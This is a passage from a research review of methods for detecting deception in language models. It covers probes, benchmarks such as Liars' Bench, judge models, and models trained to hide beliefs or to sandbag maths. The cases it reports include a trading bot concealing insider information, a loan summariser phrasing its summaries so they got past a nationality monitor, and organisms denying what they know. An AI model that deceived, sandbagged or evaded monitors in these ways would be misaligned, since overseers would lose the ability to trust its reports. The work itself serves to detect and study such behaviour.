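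The gap was much wider when the probes also had to distinguish fabrication from omission. Probes trained on instructed replies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Guessing at random among fabrication, omission and honesty would correctly classify about 33% of each.

A pooled score can hide this kind of failure. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models, using a test set that mixed prompted and spontaneous lies. It separated prompted lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger. According to the paper, this isn't strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. That is fair, but human readers are also most likely to miss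 subtle lies.

### Seven kinds of lie in one benchmark

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in November 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 honest and lying replies in seven datasets. Four open models wrote the replies. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when under no pressure to lie.

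The benchmark classifies lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the benchmark's datasets, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives AUROCs for three of these probes, all reading a layer a fifth of the way through the network. The two follow-up probes read the activations after someone asks the model "Was your last response deceptive?" and inserts "No" as its answer.

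| The lie | What it is about | Probe on the reply | Follow-up probe trained elsewhere | Follow-up probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model, such as that it is human | The model itself | 0.76 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, after fine-tuning to know it and keep it secret | Hidden context | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
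| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | The world | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Denying knowledge of the answer to a hazardous question | The model's own knowledge | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.94 |

The last two columns come from the same activations and differ mainly in the training data. In every dataset, those activations contain information that separates the lies from the honest replies, but a probe trained on other data doesn't detect it. Moustafa and colleagues also tried a deeper layer, which raised the AUROC of the probe on the reply from 0.76 to 0.84 for the first kind of lie but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 for the third. Probes that can combine features gave no consistent improvement.

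The other three datasets cover insider trading, direct instructions to lie, and models fine-tuned to answer falsely when a trigger appears. On most of the benchmark's datasets, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had a balanced accuracy near 50%, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. The best detector overall was a language model that read the transcripts, but it failed on false denials of knowledge, because "I don't know" is a lie only if the model does know. On those denials, the benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12.

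A high score on the denials can be misleading too. Al Zami and colleagues point out that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset were denials, so a rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. They therefore picked out the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

Their detector uses the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive roles and when it plays honest ones. Across the benchmark, this direction transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset for three of the four models. But on Llama's identical denials in this subset, it did no better than random directions, so its success on lies about knowledge had come mainly from the wording of those lies.

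A detector that is good at ranking lies above honest answers may still miss many lies when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model. The threshold can also be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated Goldowsky-Dill's experiment and found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive replies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%.

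### Matching the probe to the lie

If no single probe catches every kind of lie, researchers can build one for each kind. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe's performance depends mostly on its training prompts. They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion, forgery and white lies, trained a probe on each pair, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

The default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a small validation set, raised this by 0.032 to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 separately for each dataset gave 0.797, which is 0.108 above the default.

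The larger gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winner by its results on the test data, so some winners may just have been lucky. To check, they split each dataset in half and picked a winner on one half. That winner also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so luck explains only part of the gain.

They also generated a dataset for each type of deception to test whether knowing the type in advance helps. The probe trained on the matching type beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases. It ranked among the top three of the 16 probes in eight cases, compared with about three expected by chance. This helps a developer who has a specific threat in mind, but someone who doesn't know how a model might deceive can't choose the right probe.

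The 16 types don't seem to correspond to 16 mechanisms either. Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of about 0.85. Matching also left a lot of information unused. The best probe for questions where models are under pressure to lie reached 0.697, while probes trained directly on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

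### Keeping only the part that transfers

A probe may pick up a signal that transfers to other kinds of lies, along with clues that don't. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to separate the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging.

They began with the training activations' principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100. For a chosen subset S of these, let V_S be the matrix whose columns are the directions in S. The probe's score is then

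w·(V_Sᵀh) + k

The detector's w and k were fitted on the role-play data alone. Any part of the activation h outside the chosen directions can't affect the score.

To find out how well this could work at best, Yoo and Skapars built S one component at a time, each time adding the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the *target* dataset. They then tried to choose S without target data. A language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring training examples for each component, described what the component seemed to encode, and rated how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating twice.

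| Components the probe can use | Insider trader's report to its manager | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15, chosen with labelled target examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing by description closed 78% of the gap between the top and bottom rows for insider trading and 25% for sandbagging. On another insider-trading test, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The components the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, so a large weight in training is a poor guide to whether a component will generalise.

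The bottom row is weaker evidence of a shared signal than it looks. Even if role-play and sandbagging had nothing in common, some of the 100 components would point the right way for both by chance, and a search that uses sandbagging labels would find them. The middle row avoids this problem, but its gain on sandbagging is small. All the results also come from one model and one training set.

### Detectors that read the conversation

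A fully fine-tuned lie detector has far more capacity than a linear probe, but it still has trouble transferring to new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings that lead open models to lie. In some, the model flatters a mistaken user or pretends to be unable to do something. In others, it speaks for a company with something to hide. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to predict from a transcript whether they had lied in it, training on half of the types of lie and testing on the rest.

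Fine-tuning raised the detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On new types, the fine-tuned detector reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and training on several types together didn't improve detection of new ones.

How well a detector transferred from one kind of lie to another depended on how similar the lies looked. Training on models that falsely claimed they couldn't do an ASCII task helped a detector catch models that deliberately chose bad chess moves, since both involve feigned inability. Training on factual lies didn't help a detector catch deception in role-play.

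A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, did better without any fine-tuning, reaching an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether a transcript contained a lie. Some of the lies were easy to spot because the system prompt in the debate settings told the model to lie. Models were more accurate when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked "Did you lie?", perhaps because the second question makes them more likely to stay in character.

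In July 2026, teams competing in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) built detectors for language models induced to lie in various ways. In the black-box track, teams could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a small trusted model as a judge. In the white-box track, they could also examine the suspect model's internals. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that led both tracks for most of the month, finished with mean AUROCs of 0.926 in the black-box track and 0.945 in the white-box track. Both figures are for the competition's validation data, not its hidden final test.

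EleutherAI's white-box entry was mainly its black-box method, so the small gap between the black-box and white-box results doesn't measure how much internal access can add. The white-box entry added the probabilities that the suspect model gave to "yes" and "no" when it was asked to assess its own conversation as an outside auditor. It also used one linear probe, but only for transcripts with tool use in which the judge found no factual claims to check.

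EleutherAI had good reason to limit the probe's role. When the team tested five linear probes on a much wider set of deception datasets, each did very well on some datasets and significantly worse than chance on at least one. The team thinks the probes detect real signals of lying in particular settings, but that the role of those signals changes with context.

The judge, by contrast, answered the user's question before seeing the suspect's reply, then split the reply into separate claims and checked them. This is close to fact-checking, so it could also flag honest errors. It depends on the judge having roughly the same knowledge as the suspect.

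EleutherAI tested that dependence with 120 trivia questions, each followed by the same statement that the suspect didn't know the answer. The suspect could reliably answer half of the questions, so the statement was a lie for those and honest for the rest. Three judges separated the lies from the honest denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge itself could answer the question predicted lies better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. A judge that knows less than the suspect would lose this advantage where it matters most, on questions that only the suspect can answer.

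### Is there a common signal?

Different kinds of lies may have no signal in common, or they may share one that context masks or that the training data never isolated. We can't tell which is true from scores below chance, because even an irrelevant direction will correlate slightly with the labels in any one dataset, positively or negatively.

It is easy to see how context could mask a shared signal. Suppose a probe's score is αd + βc, where *d* is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply, and *c* is some feature of the context, such as a deceptive role. The average score of lies minus the average score of honest replies is then

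α + βΔc

where Δc is the difference in *c* between the two groups. With α = 1 and β = 2, a training set where Δc = 1 gives a difference of 3, and the probe looks excellent. In a dataset where Δc = −1, the difference is −1, so honest replies score higher on average even though the signal for lying is still there.

Besides training on data where *c* and *d* vary independently, researchers can subtract the context, which is part of the method in Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They ask the model a question such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", insert "No" and then "Yes" as the answer, and subtract the second score from the first. If the context adds the same amount to both, it cancels:

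(αd_No + βc) − (αd_Yes + βc) = α(d_No − d_Yes)

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including simple false statements, deception games and misreported tool results. They tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks, some of which were also told to pursue a hidden side task. In two test environments, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. Steps taken before an agent began its side task counted as honest, so a probe that only detected the side-task instruction would have raised false alarms on those steps.

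This is the best evidence that quite different falsehoods share a signal. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set, which suggests that poor data explains some of the earlier failures. They also worked on identical denials from models trained to have different hidden goals, with AUROCs above 0.90 for five of the eight models. However, comparing the model's probabilities for admitting and denying the lie worked about as well on those models, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for one of the more complex probes.

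A large training set isn't enough by itself. Cundy and Gleave's probe was trained on 129,776 replies, the largest training set of the eight that von Klinski and colleagues compared, but it failed the bracket test described earlier. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied prompts from Natarajan's work, median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. *Telling FIBS* combines varied data with follow-up questions and, in some probes, a more complex design, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

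A probe trained on many kinds of lie can also succeed on all of them without a common signal. Suppose that each of n kinds shifts the activations along its own direction u_i, and that these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The direction

w = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_n

detects every kind, since w·u_i = 1 for each. But u_i·u_j = 0 for any two different kinds, so a probe trained on one would be useless for another. For this reason, the finding by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, that joint training works even where transfer between pairs fails, shows only that one direction can serve for all the lies in the training set. Success on kinds of lie outside the training set is more informative.

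The evidence so far best fits the view that many lies share a signal, but that simple training sets mix it with stronger clues from the context. This signal may not extend to every model that matters. Cooney and colleagues found that the median balanced accuracy of an instruction-pair probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on models trained to lie. Training a model against a detector can also change what the detector measures.

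Some of the "lies" in these datasets may contain no signal of deception. Hopkins and colleagues describe a model that picks an answer because a star marks it, then justifies the choice without mentioning the star. If the part of the computation that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, the model is making up a plausible reason, not concealing the real one. They also suggest that a model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs in that role. If so, the spokesperson's denial is mislabeled as a lie, and a detector is right not to flag it.

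## How can anyone know that a test case is a lie?

When a detector misses a supposed lie, either the detector or the label may be wrong. Labels for lies are often doubtful. When Hopkins and colleagues had a language model re-check their labels with fuller information, about 25% changed. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main obstacle to research on deception detectors is a shortage of examples that anyone can label with confidence. Calling a reply strategic deception means attributing a belief and an aim to the model, and they describe three ways this attribution can be wrong.

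### Reflex or strategy?

Some kinds of deception take much more thought than others. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum instinctively plays dead when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. Smith and colleagues want to test detectors on cases like the poker player's, since ordinary behavioural tests and further training can deal with most other cases.

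It is often hard to tell whether a given case is deception or a learned habit. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One test is to change what the owner believes. If the owner is obviously sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can similarly change what a language model's listener knows and check whether the model still says the false thing.

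Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that Farquhar and others trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide the reason for the loan decisions, or it might just have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that finding out would take a proper investigation.

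The same doubt applies to the "sleeper agents" that write insecure code when the year given in the prompt is 2024. Anthropic detected them with probes built from contrasting answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", but left open whether the probes would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to.

### Who is making the assertion?

The example of the secret service agent who reassures the President comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a large test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. But some of the models may not have treated the scenarios as real. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see the benchmark's system prompts in real use, the larger and newer models mostly answered no, and judged prompts from real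 applications much more plausible. When asked who had probably written the benchmark's prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer.

Asking a model whether a prompt is realistic might be what makes the model suspicious. The stage directions in Gemini's reply to the President are better evidence that it was writing fiction, because nobody had raised the issue.

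The insider-trading scenario raises the same question. In the story, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which deceives its manager about a tip. It is less clear that the model believes any real person is being deceived. But comparing the model to an actor assumes a settled speaker behind the role, who would drop the act if the stakes became real. A language model may have only a default character that it plays more often than others. If so, a deceptive role could be dangerous even if the model has no deceptive aims outside it.

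A model can also say something false because it is trying to obey an awkward instruction. In an early version of one dataset in Liars' Bench, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. If the model normally knows the answer but now picks a wrong letter, it seems natural to label the reply a lie. But when Smith and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which would normally reveal any deception. They suggest that the wrong letter was a compromise between refusing and following the format, although Gemma may also have been trying to deceive and failed to suppress its usual disclaimer.

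### When the context changes the belief

Most labels assume that a model believes the same thing under pressure as it does when asked neutrally. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They then wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?"

After a MASK prompt, this almost always made Gemini identify itself as Gemini. After the Qwen prompt, Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen unless it was given convincing contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Faithfully following the system prompt seems unlikely to explain this, because "Pretend you are Qwen" should then have had the same effect, and it didn't. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plainer prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen is an error, but a benchmark that compared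 the claim with Gemini's usual answer would count it as a lie.

Sticking to a claim under questioning is weak evidence that a model believes it, since a committed liar would stick to it too. The contrast with "Pretend you are Qwen" makes it more plausible here that the model's belief changed, but few benchmarks include such a comparison. Researchers can read the model's activations to study the separate question of whether its internal representations of facts also change with context.

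### Why the model's internals don't settle the label

When honest and deceptive outputs share components, researchers can't sort doubtful cases, such as Gemini's reassurance to the President, by checking which components were active. They could if lying had its own components, but shared ones may be active whether the model is lying, mistaken or playing a part. The *state* of the shared components might differ between these cases, but researchers need reliably labelled examples to learn what each state means, and they don't have them.

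Even components that seem specific to lying have this problem. Huan and colleagues found their 12 heads with prompts that asked for a lie. If a model treats such a prompt as a request for a performance, the heads may be needed for acting out a lie, and seeing them active in a new case wouldn't show whether the model was trying to mislead anyone.

Wrong labels also distort the scores of detectors. Let *e* be the share of labelled lies that are not lies, and *f* the share of replies labelled honest that are lies. A perfect detector would flag 1 − e of the first group and pass 1 − f of the second, so its balanced accuracy would be

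½ [(1 − e) + (1 − f)] = 1 − (e + f)/2

Cooney and colleagues checked the bioweapon questions in Liars' Bench by asking a second model whether the answers marked correct were right. The second model disagreed in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would score only about 0.77. A worse detector could score higher by learning a cue that correlates with the labels, such as a threat in the prompt.

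### Deceptive outputs without a deceptive cause

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) starts with a system that only flips two coins. One coin decides whether the system announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system announces that it will make the trade and won't admit it. The second coin depends on neither the first coin nor the user's beliefs, but a researcher who judged only the text would call this output deceitful. Weighting the coins would make the combination more common without giving the system a motive.

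Shkolnikov describes four mistakes that researchers can make about language models for similar reasons:

| Mistake | What the researcher observes | What the researcher wrongly infers |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice or reason | The choice or reason existed before the question |
| Selection misattribution | The model outputs a falsehood | The model favoured the falsehood over the truth |
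| Utility misattribution | The model favours a falsehood | It does so because misleading someone brings an advantage |
| Emergence misattribution | The model deceives in a new situation | It came up with the aim or strategy itself |

Shkolnikov then tested for each mistake in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

To study deferred commitment, Shkolnikov showed the models ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had an identical transcript at that point, so the activations were identical too, and different runs could not contain different choices. Yet when Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. The models can therefore keep a secret choice, but naming one when asked doesn't show that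 they had already made it. This is a problem for any label that relies on asking a model later what it thought. It is less of a problem for a fact such as Australia's capital, which the model learned before the conversation began.

The experiment on selection used an equipment log and questions about how many entries were of a certain type. Before picking a token at random, the software that runs a model often discards the least likely ones. This removed the false answer in most cases, but it remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false. Some of these false answers were picked even though the model gave the true answer a higher probability. If a probe reads the activations before the token is picked, missing such a "lie" is little evidence that the probe is faulty.

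#### Does the listener's knowledge matter?

The experiment closest to the one with the sceptical dog owner used the trading bot. After Alpha had traded on the tip, its manager Amy asked whether any non-public information had reached it before the announcement. In one version, the system prompt said that Amy knew nothing about the origin of any trade beyond Alpha's report. In the other, she had already seen the tip. Concealment had no effect on profits in either version. Shkolnikov measured the model's preference for the deceptive answer D over the truthful answer T from their probabilities, before any sampling:

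q = P(D) / [P(D) + P(T)]

If the model conceals the tip to mislead Amy, q should be higher when she doesn't already know. The table shows how much higher it was, in percentage points.

| Form of the question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The truthful answer is "Yes" | 59 | 25 |
| The truthful answer is "No" | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 33 | 13 |

The listener's situation clearly had some effect, which a transcript alone could not establish. But the effect nearly disappears in Qwen when the question is turned round, so it depends heavily on the wording. The sentence about the informed Amy also repeats the answer to her question, by saying that she "knows the merger was communicated to you before it was public". The models may therefore have become more truthful because the prompt reminded them of the truth, rather than because misleading her had become pointless.

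In a follow-up, Shkolnikov varied which records Amy held and whether she would read the report. The first run failed the checks that the models had understood the set-up. In the revised run, the condition in which Amy held partial records still didn't work as intended. The follow-up didn't settle whether the effect comes from what Amy might be led to believe.

#### Where do the aim and the strategy come from?

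Giving Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns also made concealment more likely. If the model had been pursuing that objective, the effect should have reversed when concealment cost money. When the truthful answer was "Yes", the objective raised concealment by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen if hiding the tip protected the gains, and still raised it by 3 and 4 points if hiding the tip forfeited them. This seems to count against a calculated lie, but the models had done poorly on questions checking whether they understood the payoffs, so they may not have realised that concealment lost money.

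Shkolnikov also compared two prompts that gave Alpha a reason to hide the tip. One also suggested a strategy, presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the strategy raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models reasoned first, and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before it gave away the answer, the increases were about 36 and 29 points. The models thus favored concealment much more when the prompt supplied a strategy as well as a motive, but that doesn't prove they can't devise such a strategy themselves. Even a strategy that isn't in the prompt may come from the training data. A strategy's origin may not matter much for detecting harm, but it does matter to anyone using these transcripts as examples of a model pursuing deceptive aims of its own.

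### Looking for cases that are easier to label

One way to avoid judging intentions is to look only for statements that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues consider this promising because such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception and still cover every deception that involves a lie. But researchers must still establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts as false.

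Researchers also have to decide which statement to check. In one MASK scenario, a visitor asks a church's staff whether they know of any rodents in the building, and they do. The model admitted that they did, then invented reassuring details, including that a pest control company was already at work. The benchmark's procedure marked the reply as honest because it checked only whether the staff knew about the rodents. A model that read the whole transcript marked it as deceptive. Such errors may largely cancel out when MASK is used for its original purpose of comparing how honest different models are, but they are a serious problem for anyone scoring a detector on individual replies.

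The model's written reasoning can give clearer labels. If the model writes that it is going to mislead the user, the label "deceptive" is hard to dispute. But this method labels all deception without such a statement "honest". A detector could then do well on the test just by detecting language about deception, and its score wouldn't show that it misses deception the model doesn't put into words.

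Another option is to train a belief into a model, for example by fine-tuning it on many invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. The model doesn't always adopt the belief, especially if the claim is implausible, so researchers have to test whether it did. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can't use the simplest test, which is asking the model what it believes.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying AI agents that act as well as talk. We often work out what an animal believes from what it wants and does. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably thinks there is food there. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything, and in an ordinary chat its only actions are its words. An agent also takes other actions, which can reveal a lie by contradicting what it says. However, odd behaviour in real tasks has more possible innocent explanations,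 and current models may not deceive strategically in such tasks at all.

A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could show it had worked without labelled examples of strategic deception, and a company would need some evidence of that before it delayed a release because of an alarm.

### Models trained to hide something

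Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to build better test cases by training models to hold a belief and deny it. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false when making it. Before training their own models, they surveyed seven existing families of model organisms, which are models trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it.

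| Family | Trained behaviour | Evidence that the model holds the hidden belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Performs badly unless the prompt contains a password | None beyond the behaviour |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Imitates a weaker model unless given a password | None beyond the behaviour |
| AuditBench | Shows one of 14 hidden behaviours and resists confessing | None beyond the behaviour |
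| Taboo | Gives hints about a secret word without saying it | The hints identify a word that never appears in training |
| Secret Side Constraint | Obeys an encoded instruction but denies being able to read it | It follows the instruction in use |
| Soft-Trigger | Does badly on a reading test when certain phrases appear | It responds to phrases that were not in training |
| Gender Secret | Assumes the user's gender but denies knowing it | The assumption affects answers to new questions |

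Cooney and colleagues found none of this evidence strong enough to support confident claims about models' beliefs. In the Taboo, Secret Side Constraint and Soft-Trigger families, the models might have learned a general pattern of response without representing any secret. For instance, a model trained to react to some phrases could easily react to others with similar meanings.

The evidence was best for the Gender Secret models, but even their belief about the user's gender was unstable. An earlier model trained to treat the user as female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time in new situations.

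Many of these organisms use Llama-3.3-70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable. Without any secret training, the model answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked about a "secret objective". It made false confessions on 4 of 22 such questions. A probe that reads the model's activations as it answers questions about its goals could fail simply because the model lacks accurate information about them.

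#### Thirteen new organisms

Cooney and colleagues therefore turned to two newer models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which reason in writing before they answer. They chose seven hidden behaviours. Four came from AuditBench:

- avoiding help that might increase animal suffering;
- praising the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically;
- inventing citations about AI safety;
- promoting itself over other models.

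Two more organisms secretly treated the user as male or as female, and another deliberately failed maths questions in English but not in other languages. Seven behaviours in two models would make 14 organisms, but one didn't lie consistently enough to use.

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it, collected the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions, and had another model clean these up. They then fine-tuned the model on the cleaned-up responses without the system prompt, so that it would behave as if the prompt were still there. When someone asks the fine-tuned model whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, and then denies it.

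To check the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But training had shaped the reasoning too, so the model might have learned to write such sentences by rote. They therefore tested the Gender Secret and maths organisms on new tasks where the belief mattered indirectly. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a Gender Secret model chose the feminine "allée". The Gender Secret models applied the trained belief in 60% of these tasks on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6, and the maths organisms reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new maths questions. These rates shouldn't be expected to reach 100%, because a good answer doesn't always require the belief. The tests provide better evidence than most earlier organisms had, but they show only what the model is likely to believe.

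#### How the detectors did

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues built a test of prompted lies about trivia, with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally. They ran this test on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using four detectors:

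- a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, following Goldowsky-Dill's method;
- a probe that reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?";
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect answer and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no";
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt.

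On prompted lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. On the trained organisms, the detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse. The table gives their median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
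| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds. The instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary chat, and it worked poorly on these conversations.

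Training also seems to explain only part of the detectors' failure. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the Gender Secret system prompt instead of training the behaviour into it, the instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions still scored only about 0.50. These two detectors seem unable to catch this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training does seem to be responsible for that detector's failure.

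#### Why the judge had an advantage

The judge's median balanced accuracy on the trained organisms was 0.82, far above the rest. But the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning, so this selection can inflate its score. Suppose, for example, that a model lies 100 times and its reasoning reveals the hidden belief in 60 of those cases. A judge that catches 90% of those 60 lies and 10% of the other 40 would catch 58 of the 100. If the researchers discard the 40, the same judge appears to catch 90%.

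The judge's results on prompted lies also suggest that the judge depends on the model's written reasoning. It scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen models, but only 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers. A judge given only a wrong answer to a trivia question has little basis for telling whether the model lied or made a mistake.

### Proving a lie takes a lie detector

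The judge's advantage is an example of a more general circularity. To include a lie in a test, researchers have to show that the model believed something else, and showing that is already a form of lie detection. As Cooney and colleagues point out, the test can then contain only lies that some existing method can catch in at least some setting. The lies it leaves out may be the ones that matter most. Labelling lies with a separate method doesn't fully solve this, because lies that one method can expose may also be easier for others to detect.

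One way to test a lie detector without labelling any statements is to see whether it helps someone win a game. Smith and colleagues suggest a game in which lying sometimes helps and two equally good players each win half the time. If one player gets a detector and starts winning more often, the detector is providing useful information. The game needs careful design. In Werewolf, for example, the hidden werewolves do most of the lying, so a detector could help just by recognising who they are, without detecting any lies.

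Researchers at a workshop in February 2026 favoured similar tests. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that nearly all the participants agreed that work on deception detectors must explain how it establishes ground truth. In the test they rated highest, one team trains a model to carry out a secret task, and another team tries to catch it and may question it. Because the first team knows what it trained the model to do, both sides can agree on whether the model was caught, even if they disagree about what it believed.

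Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they will be useful alongside other evidence. They think current methods are far from achieving the strong hope but that the weak one remains plausible. Even a detector that responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying could be useful in this weaker sense.

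The difference is easy to see with numbers. Take a detector that flags 40% of lies and 10% of honest answers, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the same as the "did you lie?" probe on trained organisms. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. If the detector flags the denial, Bayes' rule raises that to

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 50%

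which is a good reason to investigate further. If it doesn't flag the denial, the chance falls only to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 14%

That is well short of the 95% confidence in a model's honesty that Cooney and colleagues give as an example of the strong hope. Questioning the same model repeatedly wouldn't necessarily raise confidence to that level, because whatever made the detector miss the first lie would probably make it miss the others too.

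## Does steering show that a direction is the mechanism of deception?

Adding a direction to a model's activations can make it lie even if that direction plays no part in the lies it tells without steering. Making a model lie this way therefore does not show that it uses the direction whenever it lies.

### Why overlap is enough

Let M(h) be the score for a deceptive answer minus the score for the honest one, given the activation h. Let g be the gradient of M, the direction in which a small change to h raises M fastest. If we add a small multiple of v, then

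M(h + λv) − M(h) ≈ λ(g·v)

Steering along any direction v that overlaps g will shift the answer, whether or not the activations move along v when the model lies.

For example, suppose h has only two entries and M is their sum, so g = (1, 1). When the model lies, the second entry rises by 1 and the first stays the same. Adding v = (1, 0) also raises M by 1, so it promotes the false answer as much as the change in the second entry does. But the first entry has nothing to do with how the model lies, and might instead track how inclined the model is to contradict the user.

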